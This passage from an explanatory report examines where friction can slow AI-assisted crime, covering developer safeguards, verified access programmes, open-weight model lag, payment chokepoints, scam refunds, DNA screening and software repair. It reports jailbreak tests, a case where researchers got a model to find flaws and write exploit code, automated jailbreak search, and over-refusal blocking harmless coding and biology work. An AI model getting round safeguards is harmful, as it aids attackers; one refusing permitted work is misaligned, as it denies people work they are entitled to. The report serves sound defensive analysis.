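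Dupont and colleagues analysed the forums using a general theory of how inventions spread. In this theory, a few enthusiasts experiment first, most people wait for results, and then use spreads quickly before levelling off. On a graph this makes an S-shaped curve, and a study done during the flat early part would find very little. Dupont and colleagues think that the theory needs adapting to criminals, who work amid distrust and police pressure, and that it was too early to say how steep their curve would be. Events since then fit an S-shaped curve, although such a curve can be fitted to many histories after the fact.

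The other part of the explanation is that the two kinds of evidence measure different parts of the formula. Forum studies mainly measure how many people are adopting AI, while a regulator's count reflects the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts per attacker and the success rate. A few people with good AI agents could raise that count sharply while most forum members carried on as before. The criminals whom the consultancy NorForge watched paid about $4 per target, so cost would hardly have stopped them from attacking thousands.

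If the rise happened because attacks became easier to repeat, SaferAI's simulated experts were wrong to expect that attempts per attacker would never be the most important factor. The British agency's description of faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks suggests that they may have been wrong, but it doesn't settle the question. Twice as many attackers, each making twice as many attempts with twice the chance of success, would also produce an eightfold rise like Japan's. Counts of successful breaches aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but counts of failed attempts would help. If failures rose as steeply as breaches, the cause was mostly a larger number of attacks. If failures rose less steeply, attackers got better at getting in.

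## Which chokepoints can AI developers' safeguards reach?

An AI company can interfere with an attack only at the steps where the attacker uses its model. It can't, for example, stop a money mule from withdrawing cash. But when an attacker does use its model, the company, unlike a shop that sells crowbars, can watch how the tool is used and stop helping.

OpenAI tries to put its safeguards where attackers need the most help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts identified the main bottlenecks on the way to a biological weapon for several kinds of attacker, from people acting alone to state programmes. The company is less concerned about its safeguards missing a single harmful answer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated advice on problems at several steps. It therefore relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction".

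### What makes a step worth guarding

A good chokepoint for an AI developer is a step that many attacks need, that attackers have few ways to complete without the model's help, and that the developer can see and tell apart from lawful work.

Anthropic applies the test about substitutes to software flaws. It tries to stop Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. If those models can find a flaw too, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 help somebody fix it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. Helping an attacker find it before any other tool could do so would have been serious, but the same help today would make no difference because every scanner detects it.

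Whether a step looks lawful often depends more on who the customer is than on what they request. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gives this as a reason to verify users, and says the company may restrict its more permissive models where it can't see how people use them.

The table applies the four tests to five steps. The answers are rough judgements based on the evidence about each kind of attack.

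| Step | Do many attacks need it? | Are substitutes scarce? | Can the developer see it? | Does it differ from lawful work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a persuasive message | Yes | No | Yes | Barely |
| Finding unknown flaws in well-protected software | No, most attacks use familiar weaknesses | Yes | Yes | Only in who is asking |
| Moving through a compromised network | Yes, in larger intrusions | Partly | Yes | Only in who has permission |
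| Solving problems in laboratory work on a dangerous agent | Yes, for biological weapons | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
| Moving stolen money | Yes, in most frauds | Yes | No | Sometimes |

None of the five passes every test, which is a good reason to combine several kinds of safeguard. For example, checking a user's identity can distinguish a hired tester from an intruder when their requests are identical.

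### Refusing or blocking a request

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and these refusals can affect any step an attacker asks about. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test using jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks for cyberattacks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The gap was much wider in one high-risk biology category, where Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%.

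The comparison is biased in favour of Astra, the new model, because OpenAI's automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat older models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra can't simply have learned to recognise them all.

Attackers can also try again. If 8.5% of attempts get past the model, as in OpenAI's test, ten independent attempts give a 59% chance that at least one works. But OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that an ordinary user would also have to get past.

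Classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers. OpenAI uses a fast one to pick out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower one to judge whether an answer breaks the rules. Another kind monitors patterns inside the model as it writes, and can pause an answer until a further check is complete.

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 sort cybersecurity requests into four categories:

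- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or hiding from security software, which they should always block;
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or moving through a network, which they should also block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate testers;
- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, many of which they allow;
- benign uses, such as fixing code and studying logs, which they should allow.

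Fraud falls outside these categories unless it involves something like malicious software.

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one has to look very innocent to get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. But within days of the model's release, researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June by imposing export controls. Anthropic had no quick way to check customers' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

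According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how Fable 5 would do against a new technique. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

The technique was of little use to attackers. When Anthropic tested weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the same demonstration. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the incident down, but if its tests are right, the new block makes work harder for honest programmers and barely hinders attackers. By Anthropic's own criterion about substitutes, the safeguard was poorly placed.

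Blocking requests is more promising when an attacker needs the model's help repeatedly. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who needed five harmful answers, each with a 17.1% chance of being given, would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting all five on the first attempt. Rephrasing refused questions improves those odds, but it also gives the company more reasons to look at the account.

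### Watching the whole account

Requests that look harmless one at a time can add up to harm. The main response is to judge an account by its whole history. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it by machine or by hand, monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, or suspend it. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse most requests with both offensive and defensive uses when OpenAI switches on a stricter policy for suspicious users.

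These intermediate steps are useful because a ban can also block defenders when their work resembles that of attackers. OpenAI makes the same point, and sometimes invites a flagged user to apply for verified access. Businesses that build products on its models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

Developers who monitor accounts need a way to distinguish serious attackers from the rest. In the study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found that the best single marker was asking Claude for help moving through a network. Accounts that did this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Developing malicious software was not a useful marker because most accounts did it, including many with low scores. Whether people used the chatbot, the coding agent or the API did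 not help distinguish serious attackers either.

Part of that result is circular, because Anthropic's scoring gives the most weight to activities such as moving through a network. Few accounts showed this marker, so it will also miss most offenders. It appears late, when the attacker may already be inside a victim's network. Anthropic has expanded its detectors to cover the activities associated with high scores, and is developing others for attacks in which an AI agent carries out many steps by itself.

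Anthropic banned all these accounts. A banned attacker loses the account and any work in progress, but we can't tell from the number of bans how many people gave up. As with blocked car thieves, some probably stopped and others went elsewhere. Anthropic also shares technical details and findings with governments and other companies, which can make it harder for a banned user to start again with another provider. Reports to the police can do more, because the police can investigate the person behind the account.

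### Checking who is asking

Professional security testers break into their clients' systems with permission, and their requests to an AI model can be identical to a criminal's. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore relax some safeguards for people who prove who they are.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as responding to intrusions and analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access covers authorised break-ins and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 approved users each. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids. It is limited to 25 users and involves a review with the US government. Anthropic still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier.

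OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. Its Blue tier gives approved defenders general models with fewer restrictions, and its Red tier gives them models specially trained for cybersecurity. The figures below, from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and its Astra system card, show the share of requests that the general models completed.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, ordinary access | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
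|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits that demonstrate a flaw | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for testing | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced requests, such as chains of exploits | 1.5% | 2.0% | – | 3.5% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue removed the classifiers but left the model's own training in place, so the table shows which of the two blocked each kind of request. Without the classifiers, completions of the demonstration exploits rose from 5% to 90%, so the classifiers had been blocking most of them. Completions of the advanced requests barely changed, because the model itself had been trained to refuse them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only in the Red tier, completed 95.0% of the advanced requests, compared with 57.3% for the previous specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

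These figures measure how much verified defenders gain, but they don't show how many attackers the checks deter. The checks clearly make an attack riskier, because an applicant has to reveal who he is, or steal or invent an identity that passes. That will probably be much harder for a novice acting on impulse than for a state agency.

An attacker might also take over an account that has already passed the checks. To prevent this, OpenAI has required individual members to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic will tighten its sign-in rules for Defense Access on 15 December. It also requires members to let it keep records of their use so that it can look for misuse, but some organisations are exempt for internal work, which makes misuse there harder to detect.

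### Leaving the skill out of the model

All these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't watch accounts or check identities, and other people can retrain the model to stop refusing, as they had with the two "uncensored" models in the AI Security Institute's fraud study. A developer that wants to limit misuse of an open-weight model has to take most of its precautions before release.

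Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%. If the test reflected real attacks, an attacker using K3.1 Pro would succeed about a tenth less often than with a version trained on that material, but almost two and a half times as often as with the previous model.

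So the model kept most of its hacking ability. Some of that ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot AI wanted to improve; the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises "major advances in coding". An attacker with enough expertise could also try to train the missing skill back in. That would take more work than removing refusals, because the model would have to learn something new.

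Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considers Moonshot's account of this unusually frank for a product launch, but notes that outsiders couldn't check any of its figures until the weights came out. Even a modest reduction may be worthwhile in an open-weight model, because the developer can't correct copies people have already downloaded.

### What a safeguard costs the attacker

Refusal rates, classifier scores and completion rates are hard to compare with one another. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed judging all defences by the cost they add for an attacker at each stage of the attack chain. The method uses the same cost estimates as their work on bottlenecks. An evaluator would estimate what a stage costs without AI, what it costs with AI, and how much of the difference a safeguard restores. They did not use the method to test any particular safeguard.

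Suppose that finding and exploiting a flaw costs an attacker $200,000 without AI and $20,000 with an unguarded model, a saving of $180,000. Safeguards that cost another $50,000 to bypass would offset 28% of that saving. A safeguard with a 99% refusal rate would offset very little if the attacker could bypass it in an afternoon.

The calculation has to include other ways to do the same job, since an attacker will choose the cheapest:

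cost to the attacker = the lowest of (guarded model, open-weight model, no AI)

If an open-weight model could do the work for $40,000, the attacker would use that instead of paying $70,000. The safeguards would then restore only $20,000, or 11%, and strengthening them would not raise the attacker's cost any further. If no open-weight model could do the work, every improvement to the safeguards would raise the attacker's cost until it reached $200,000.

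The cost also depends on how often an attacker can reuse a jailbreak. If the $50,000 buys a technique that works in 100 attacks, it adds only $500 to the cost of each. That is why companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic has drafted a scale with other companies for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools is rated 0 regardless of the other factors.

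OpenAI has published one figure that gives some idea of how much computing it takes to find jailbreaks. One part of its automated search used about 200,000 hours on A100-equivalent chips, or nearly 23 years on a single chip. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then took measures against these jailbreaks. But the searchers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which an attacker can't do, and the figure leaves out the computing that the attacking models used. Four outside companies also tested Astra and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

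Safeguards probably can't restore much of the effort that AI removes from early stages such as reconnaissance, because the requests look like office work and attackers can use free search engines instead.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The strongest objection to developers' safeguards follows from the $40,000 example. If a free model can do the work, blocking a commercial one only changes which model the attacker uses. How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do now.

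In cybersecurity, open-weight models are about half a year behind the leading closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry finds that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores where the leading closed models did six to seven months earlier. The AI Security Institute had previously estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

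The estimated lag is shorter for general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Moonshot's removal of hacking data might explain a little of the difference between the general and cyber lags, but it can't affect GLM-5.3. The estimates also use different tests.

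British and American government testers tried an earlier model, Kimi K3, on a simulated company network. According to TechInformed, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had directed it and given it initial access. A closed model's refusal to help with such attacks therefore protects less than it did in the spring, when only closed models could carry them out.

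Safeguards matter more for the hardest work, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems, where open-weight models still fall short. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and if open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one would match it around March 2027. Until then, Astra's safeguards keep that ability away from most attackers, and software makers can find and fix the flaws first. The institute warns that open models' growing cyber ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", since nobody can take back published weights.

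Safeguards on closed models may also slow open ones. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs. The Decoder notes that Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity fits this accusation. Fable's classifiers block many cyber requests, so a model trained on its answers would have had fewer good examples of hacking. This is speculation, and Kimi K3 would have the same weakness if Moonshot lacked suitable training data of its own.

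### What blocks cost defenders

The leading models often refuse requests from many security professionals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Safeguards also block some work that is barely about security. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. A cyber safeguard blocked the request.

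Safeguards have hindered biologists more. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model, arguing that the alternative was to delay the whole model's release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Fable 5 still wouldn't help with professional virology, toxicology or drug design. Anthropic has since set up a separate verification programme for life scientists, which covers other Claude models.

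The blocks were broad enough to distort tests of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that they cut Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. The August update has probably reduced this effect, since the article describes how blocked requests were handled before then.

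In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards refused more harmful biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, but the share of harmless requests they allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. If a company received a million biology requests and one in 1,000 was harmful, the newer safeguards would stop 167 more harmful requests and about 37,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. The one-in-1,000 rate is hypothetical, and SecureBio's test questions may be harder to classify than ordinary ones. Refusing 220 harmless requests may be acceptable to stop one request for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, but it would not be worthwhile to stop one about a software flaw that any scanner can find.

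Verified access eases this problem, but it takes time and favours established organisations. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though demand has made the wait longer. An attacker who settles for an open-weight model can start the same day. A small testing firm must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers, unless it has a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw.

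## What friction can be put back outside the AI system?

The developer of an open-weight model has no control over an attacker who runs it, but the attacker may still need things that no model can supply. A fraudster has to move money from a victim's account to one he can use. Laboratory work requires materials that someone must order. An intruder needs a machine that he can connect to and that has a weakness its owner hasn't fixed. Banks, suppliers and system owners control these steps, and any friction they add affects attackers regardless of which model they use.

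The best-documented search for such a step concerned email spam, a decade before chatbots could write it.

### The banks behind the spam

In 2010 most of the effort against spam went into filtering emails and taking down websites. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced everything a spam business needed to make money from an email. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, picked out the sites that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and bought things from them. Hutchings and Pastrana later noted that this closely resembles writing a crime script.

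One order involved businesses or computers in six countries. An email advertising Viagra led to a site whose web address came from a Russian registrar. The computer that directed visitors to the site was in China, and the site was on a machine in Brazil. The payment page ran from Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan took the money. Ten days later the pills arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

Defenders could interfere at any of these points. Levchenko and colleagues proposed judging each one by what its loss would cost the seller:

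cost to the seller = cost of a replacement + sales lost while finding one

Sellers could replace a web address or a hosting company quickly and cheaply, because new addresses cost less than a dollar in bulk and thousands of companies offered hosting. This made the registrar that had supplied almost 40% of the advertised addresses a weaker target than its share suggested.

Registration and banking were both concentrated, but only the banks were a chokepoint, because they were much harder to replace. The researchers could trace the payments for 76 purchases, and these went through just 13 banks. Three banks served the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam. Sellers needed a merchant account to take card payments, and opening one took days or weeks of checks. The researchers kept ordering for another four months and saw only one new bank.

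The 95% is a share of spam, not of sales. Levchenko and colleagues weighted each seller by how much spam advertised it, and a heavily advertised seller may sell very little. They also assumed that all of a seller's sites used the same bank, which their purchases almost always confirmed.

They expected direct pressure on the foreign banks to work slowly, partly because the sales might be legal in the banks' own countries. They suggested instead that American card issuers refuse certain payments to a list of banks. A few test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts.

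### What happened when the accounts closed

Brand owners also used the card networks by complaining to them about sellers. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that a network passes a complaint to the seller's bank with a warning about fines. The bank investigates, and unless it contests the complaint, it must prevent further sales of that kind or face rising fines. According to Savage (2013), one of the *Click Trajectories* researchers, Microsoft began filing complaints in November 2011.

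The complaints let the researchers test their idea. For *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), they completed 429 orders from 40 pharmacy and software operations over two years. Whenever a merchant account was no longer used, they recorded what happened when they next tried to buy from the same operation.

| Next attempt to buy | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
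|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Succeeded through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly made sellers switch banks and seldom put them out of business, but switching could still be very expensive. Banks commonly hold back about 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. A seller who lost an account would probably forfeit that money, which in many cases could exceed $1 million.

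Software sellers did much worse than pharmacies after complaints. Of the software accounts that received a complaint, 38% led to no further successful purchase, compared with 18% of those that didn't. For pharmacies the figures were 13% and 18%, so complaints didn't make closure any more likely. Only 16 software accounts received a complaint, which is too few to rely on, but the sellers' own conversations also suggest that they were struggling. On a Russian-language forum, one participant wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade in pirated software, and a week later that all the operations had closed.

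McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. The complaints covered every software operation and continued whenever one moved to new accounts, so even banks that specialised in risky clients had no reason to accept these operations. Complaints against pharmacies were less consistent, and the pharmacies had a larger and more profitable business to defend.

The surviving pharmacies grew suspicious of their customers, any of whom might be an investigator, and added extra checks. These drove away real buyers too, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. The checks also make the table harder to interpret, since some purchases may have failed because the seller recognised the researchers, not because it had lost its bank.

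An AI agent could now do much of what a spam business does, including writing the emails, building the shop and answering customers, but it would still need a bank willing to take the money. The spam sellers depended on cards because their customers would go elsewhere if paying was awkward, and their attempts to use PayPal and Bitcoin mostly failed. Fraud is harder to stop by cutting off card payments, because a fraudster can talk a victim through a more awkward way to pay.

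### Making banks pay for scams

In October 2024 Britain began requiring banks and other payment firms to refund most people who are tricked into transferring money to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Making the receiving bank pay is an important control on money mules because it gives that bank a financial reason to find their accounts.

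The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the first year. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that these scams took 21% less money per month than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 40,000 a month to 35,000.

Frontier credits the rule with at least part of the fall, because firms with more to lose under it improved more. The five firms with the highest rates of scam money received, relative to their total payments, cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway and the rule covered every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

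Some of the fraud probably moved to other channels. Reported losses to scams involving international payments, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although that increase began well before the rule.

Whether the rule was worth its cost depends partly on how much fraud it displaced. Frontier puts the extra cost to firms at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. In the most pessimistic case, where the whole £39 million rise in international scams was displacement, the real reduction would be only £34 million, less than the rule cost. Frontier thinks its estimate is conservative, because scams would probably have grown without the rule, partly through fraudsters' use of AI.

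Victims are clearly getting more of their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms returned 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. Frontier finds that the share of losses refunded across all claims, including ineligible ones, rose from 54% to 65%.

Critics of refunds worry that people will take less care if someone else bears the loss. Firms have rejected only about 3% of claims for carelessness, though some firms told Frontier that the carelessness exception is hard to use. The regulator sees no sign that customers have become much less cautious, but only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the refund rule. People who haven't heard of the rule can't become careless because of it, so carelessness may increase as more people learn about it.

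Since 30 October 2024, British firms have also been allowed to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) sets out the conditions. The firm must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the end of the next business day, and must need the time to question the customer or someone else. The FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) makes clear that the law doesn't oblige firms to delay payments. When a member of parliament asked in June 2026 how effective the power had been, the Treasury minister Blake (2026) replied that its use was a matter for the firms. Frontier lists payment holds among the measures firms took against scams, but its estimate covers all the measures together.

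Delaying a payment gives the victim time to have doubts and the bank time to phone. In terms of routine activity theory, the delay gives a guardian, someone who can prevent the crime, the time to intervene that instant payments had removed.

### Scams that start somewhere else

The British refund rule applies only once the money is about to move. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework also covers the places where scammers meet their victims. Banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms will have to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide from ASIC, one of Australia's financial regulators. Most of these duties begin on 31 March 2027, so the law has no results yet. Australians reported losing A$2.18 billion to scams in 2025, according to The Adviser's *Scams prevention starts outside the perimeter* (2026), and losses under the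 new law can be compared with that figure.

Companies could face a penalty of up to A$50 million for each breach of the rules. Gilbert + Tobin (2026), an Australian law firm, also describes a proposal to refund verified losses below A$3,000 automatically, without a full investigation. The Australian Banking Association (*ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework*, 2026) supports prioritising prevention but wants the scheme to make Australia "a less, not more attractive target". Automatic refunds could work against that if they attract false claims. In Britain, firms have rejected only 0.5% of claims by value because the customer invented the scam, though some firms suspect more false claims than they can prove.

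Britain may also extend its controls to platforms. On 1 December 2026 the government backed proposals by Ofcom, the communications regulator, that would make it harder for scammers to open advertising accounts or return after being banned, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*. Ofcom is still consulting on the proposals.

### Ordering DNA and flying drones

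Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Because the DNA is a physical product from an identifiable supplier, these checks can stop someone even after a chatbot has helped them.

In the United States, the legal basis for these checks is uncertain. The government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A framework of April 2024 required researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the office to ask whether it had done so. In July 2026, Congress's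 research service couldn't determine whether it had, according to Legis1 (2026).

A condition on grants also covers only people with grants. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026 would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill would apply to every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and simulated attacks to test the screening. A rule for every supplier would also protect careful ones from losing business to cheaper competitors that skip the checks. In spring 2026, the bill's entry in AIP's legislative tracker, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action after its introduction.

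Audits matter because a supplier can claim to screen orders without doing it well. Mackelprang (2025), in recommendations compiled for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, proposed that from January 2026 federal grant holders buy only from suppliers whose screening had passed an outside test. Even with good tests, nobody could count the attacks that screening prevents, because attacks would be very rare anyway and a person who expects to be refused may never place an order.

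Drone identification has a firmer legal basis. The US Federal Aviation Administration has enforced its Remote ID rule since March 2024. The rule requires most drones to broadcast an identifier, their position and the location of either the pilot or the take-off point. Britain began phasing in a similar requirement in January 2026. These rules make it easier to trace careless pilots and people who misuse a drone on impulse. Smugglers have good reason not to comply. Their drones may then stand out among those that do, if the police have receivers and know how to use them. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office found that the local police it spoke to knew little about Remote ID.

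### The race to repair software

Fixing a software flaw blocks every attacker who would have used it. AI has made flaws much quicker to find, but a program's maintainers still have to check each report, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and get users to install it.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found in other people's software. A critical review by the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the other reports may have been too recent for maintainers to have fixed the flaws, and the ledger may lag behind the repairs.

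Faster discovery doesn't help if repair is the slow step. If a project receives 50 valid reports a month and can resolve 20, its backlog grows by 360 a year. If AI doubles the number of reports, the backlog grows by 960 a year. AI can also write repairs, which may narrow the gap, but somebody has to decide whether to trust them.

Neglected security precautions may be a more urgent problem than the unrepaired flaws. If Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is right that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, most victims could have protected themselves without waiting for new repairs. But many organisations have neglected such precautions for years, usually because they lack staff or money or can't switch a system off. The agency's judgement also covers only the attacks it saw, and intrusions through unknown flaws are harder to notice.

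### Which controls could AI wear down?

Identity checks look the most vulnerable. A bank opening an account, a DNA supplier vetting a customer and a platform approving an advertiser all rely on documents, correspondence or video to establish who someone is. AI can imitate all of these, and scam compounds already use face-swapping software to deceive their victims. Many controls depend on the same kinds of evidence, so better forgeries would weaken several at once.

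Payment delays have a different weakness. They work only if the victim has second thoughts or listens to the bank, and an AI agent can keep talking to the victim for the whole 72 hours. Warnings in a banking app have the same problem, because a few lines of text have to outweigh trust that a fraudster has spent weeks building.

Rules that assign the loss should last better. If a money mule opens an account with a convincing forgery, the receiving bank still owes half the refund, so it has a reason to replace a check that has stopped working. A merchant can still lose his held-back revenue, however good his paperwork was. A software repair, once installed, also doesn't depend on recognising anyone.

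### What honest users pay

Britain's scam controls have made some payments slower and more troublesome. Frontier finds that the extra friction falls mainly on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or abroad, on suspected mules and on customers who may be vulnerable. It found no clear sign that people use instant payments less. But a three-day hold is serious for someone buying a house or paying a builder, even if such cases hardly affect the totals.

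A bank that must pay for fraud can protect itself by turning away anyone who looks risky. Firms and other interested parties told Frontier that they feared this, though the evaluation covers too short a period to show whether it will happen. Migrants, young people and others with little financial history would be most likely to lose out, because banks have the least to check about them. The World Bank's *The Bangkok Blueprint for Fraud-Resilient Financial Services* (2026), which sets out 12 considerations for tackling online fraud, names financial inclusion as one of its aims, partly for this reason. People who can't get an ordinary account may end up with services that protect them less.

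Most of these controls also involve watching people who have done nothing wrong. British firms have expanded their monitoring of customers' behaviour. More than half of the 23 that answered Frontier's question had used outside companies to help fight scams, partly to build profiles of customers and payments. Australia's Treasury has asked the public whether its draft rules strike the right balance with privacy. In the United States, a drone hobbyist argued in court that Remote ID amounted to a search without a warrant. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2022, reasoning that people who fly drones in the open can't generally expect their location to be private.

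The cost often takes up a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. For most firms in Frontier's sample, refund costs either fell after the rule or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but for one firm they rose by 2.6% of revenue. A small DNA supplier or a volunteer software project could face a similar problem, because a check that requires expert staff costs much the same whether it covers a hundred orders or a hundred thousand. Governments could pay for shared screening tools or for people to repair widely used free software, which would spread the cost among everyone the friction protects.
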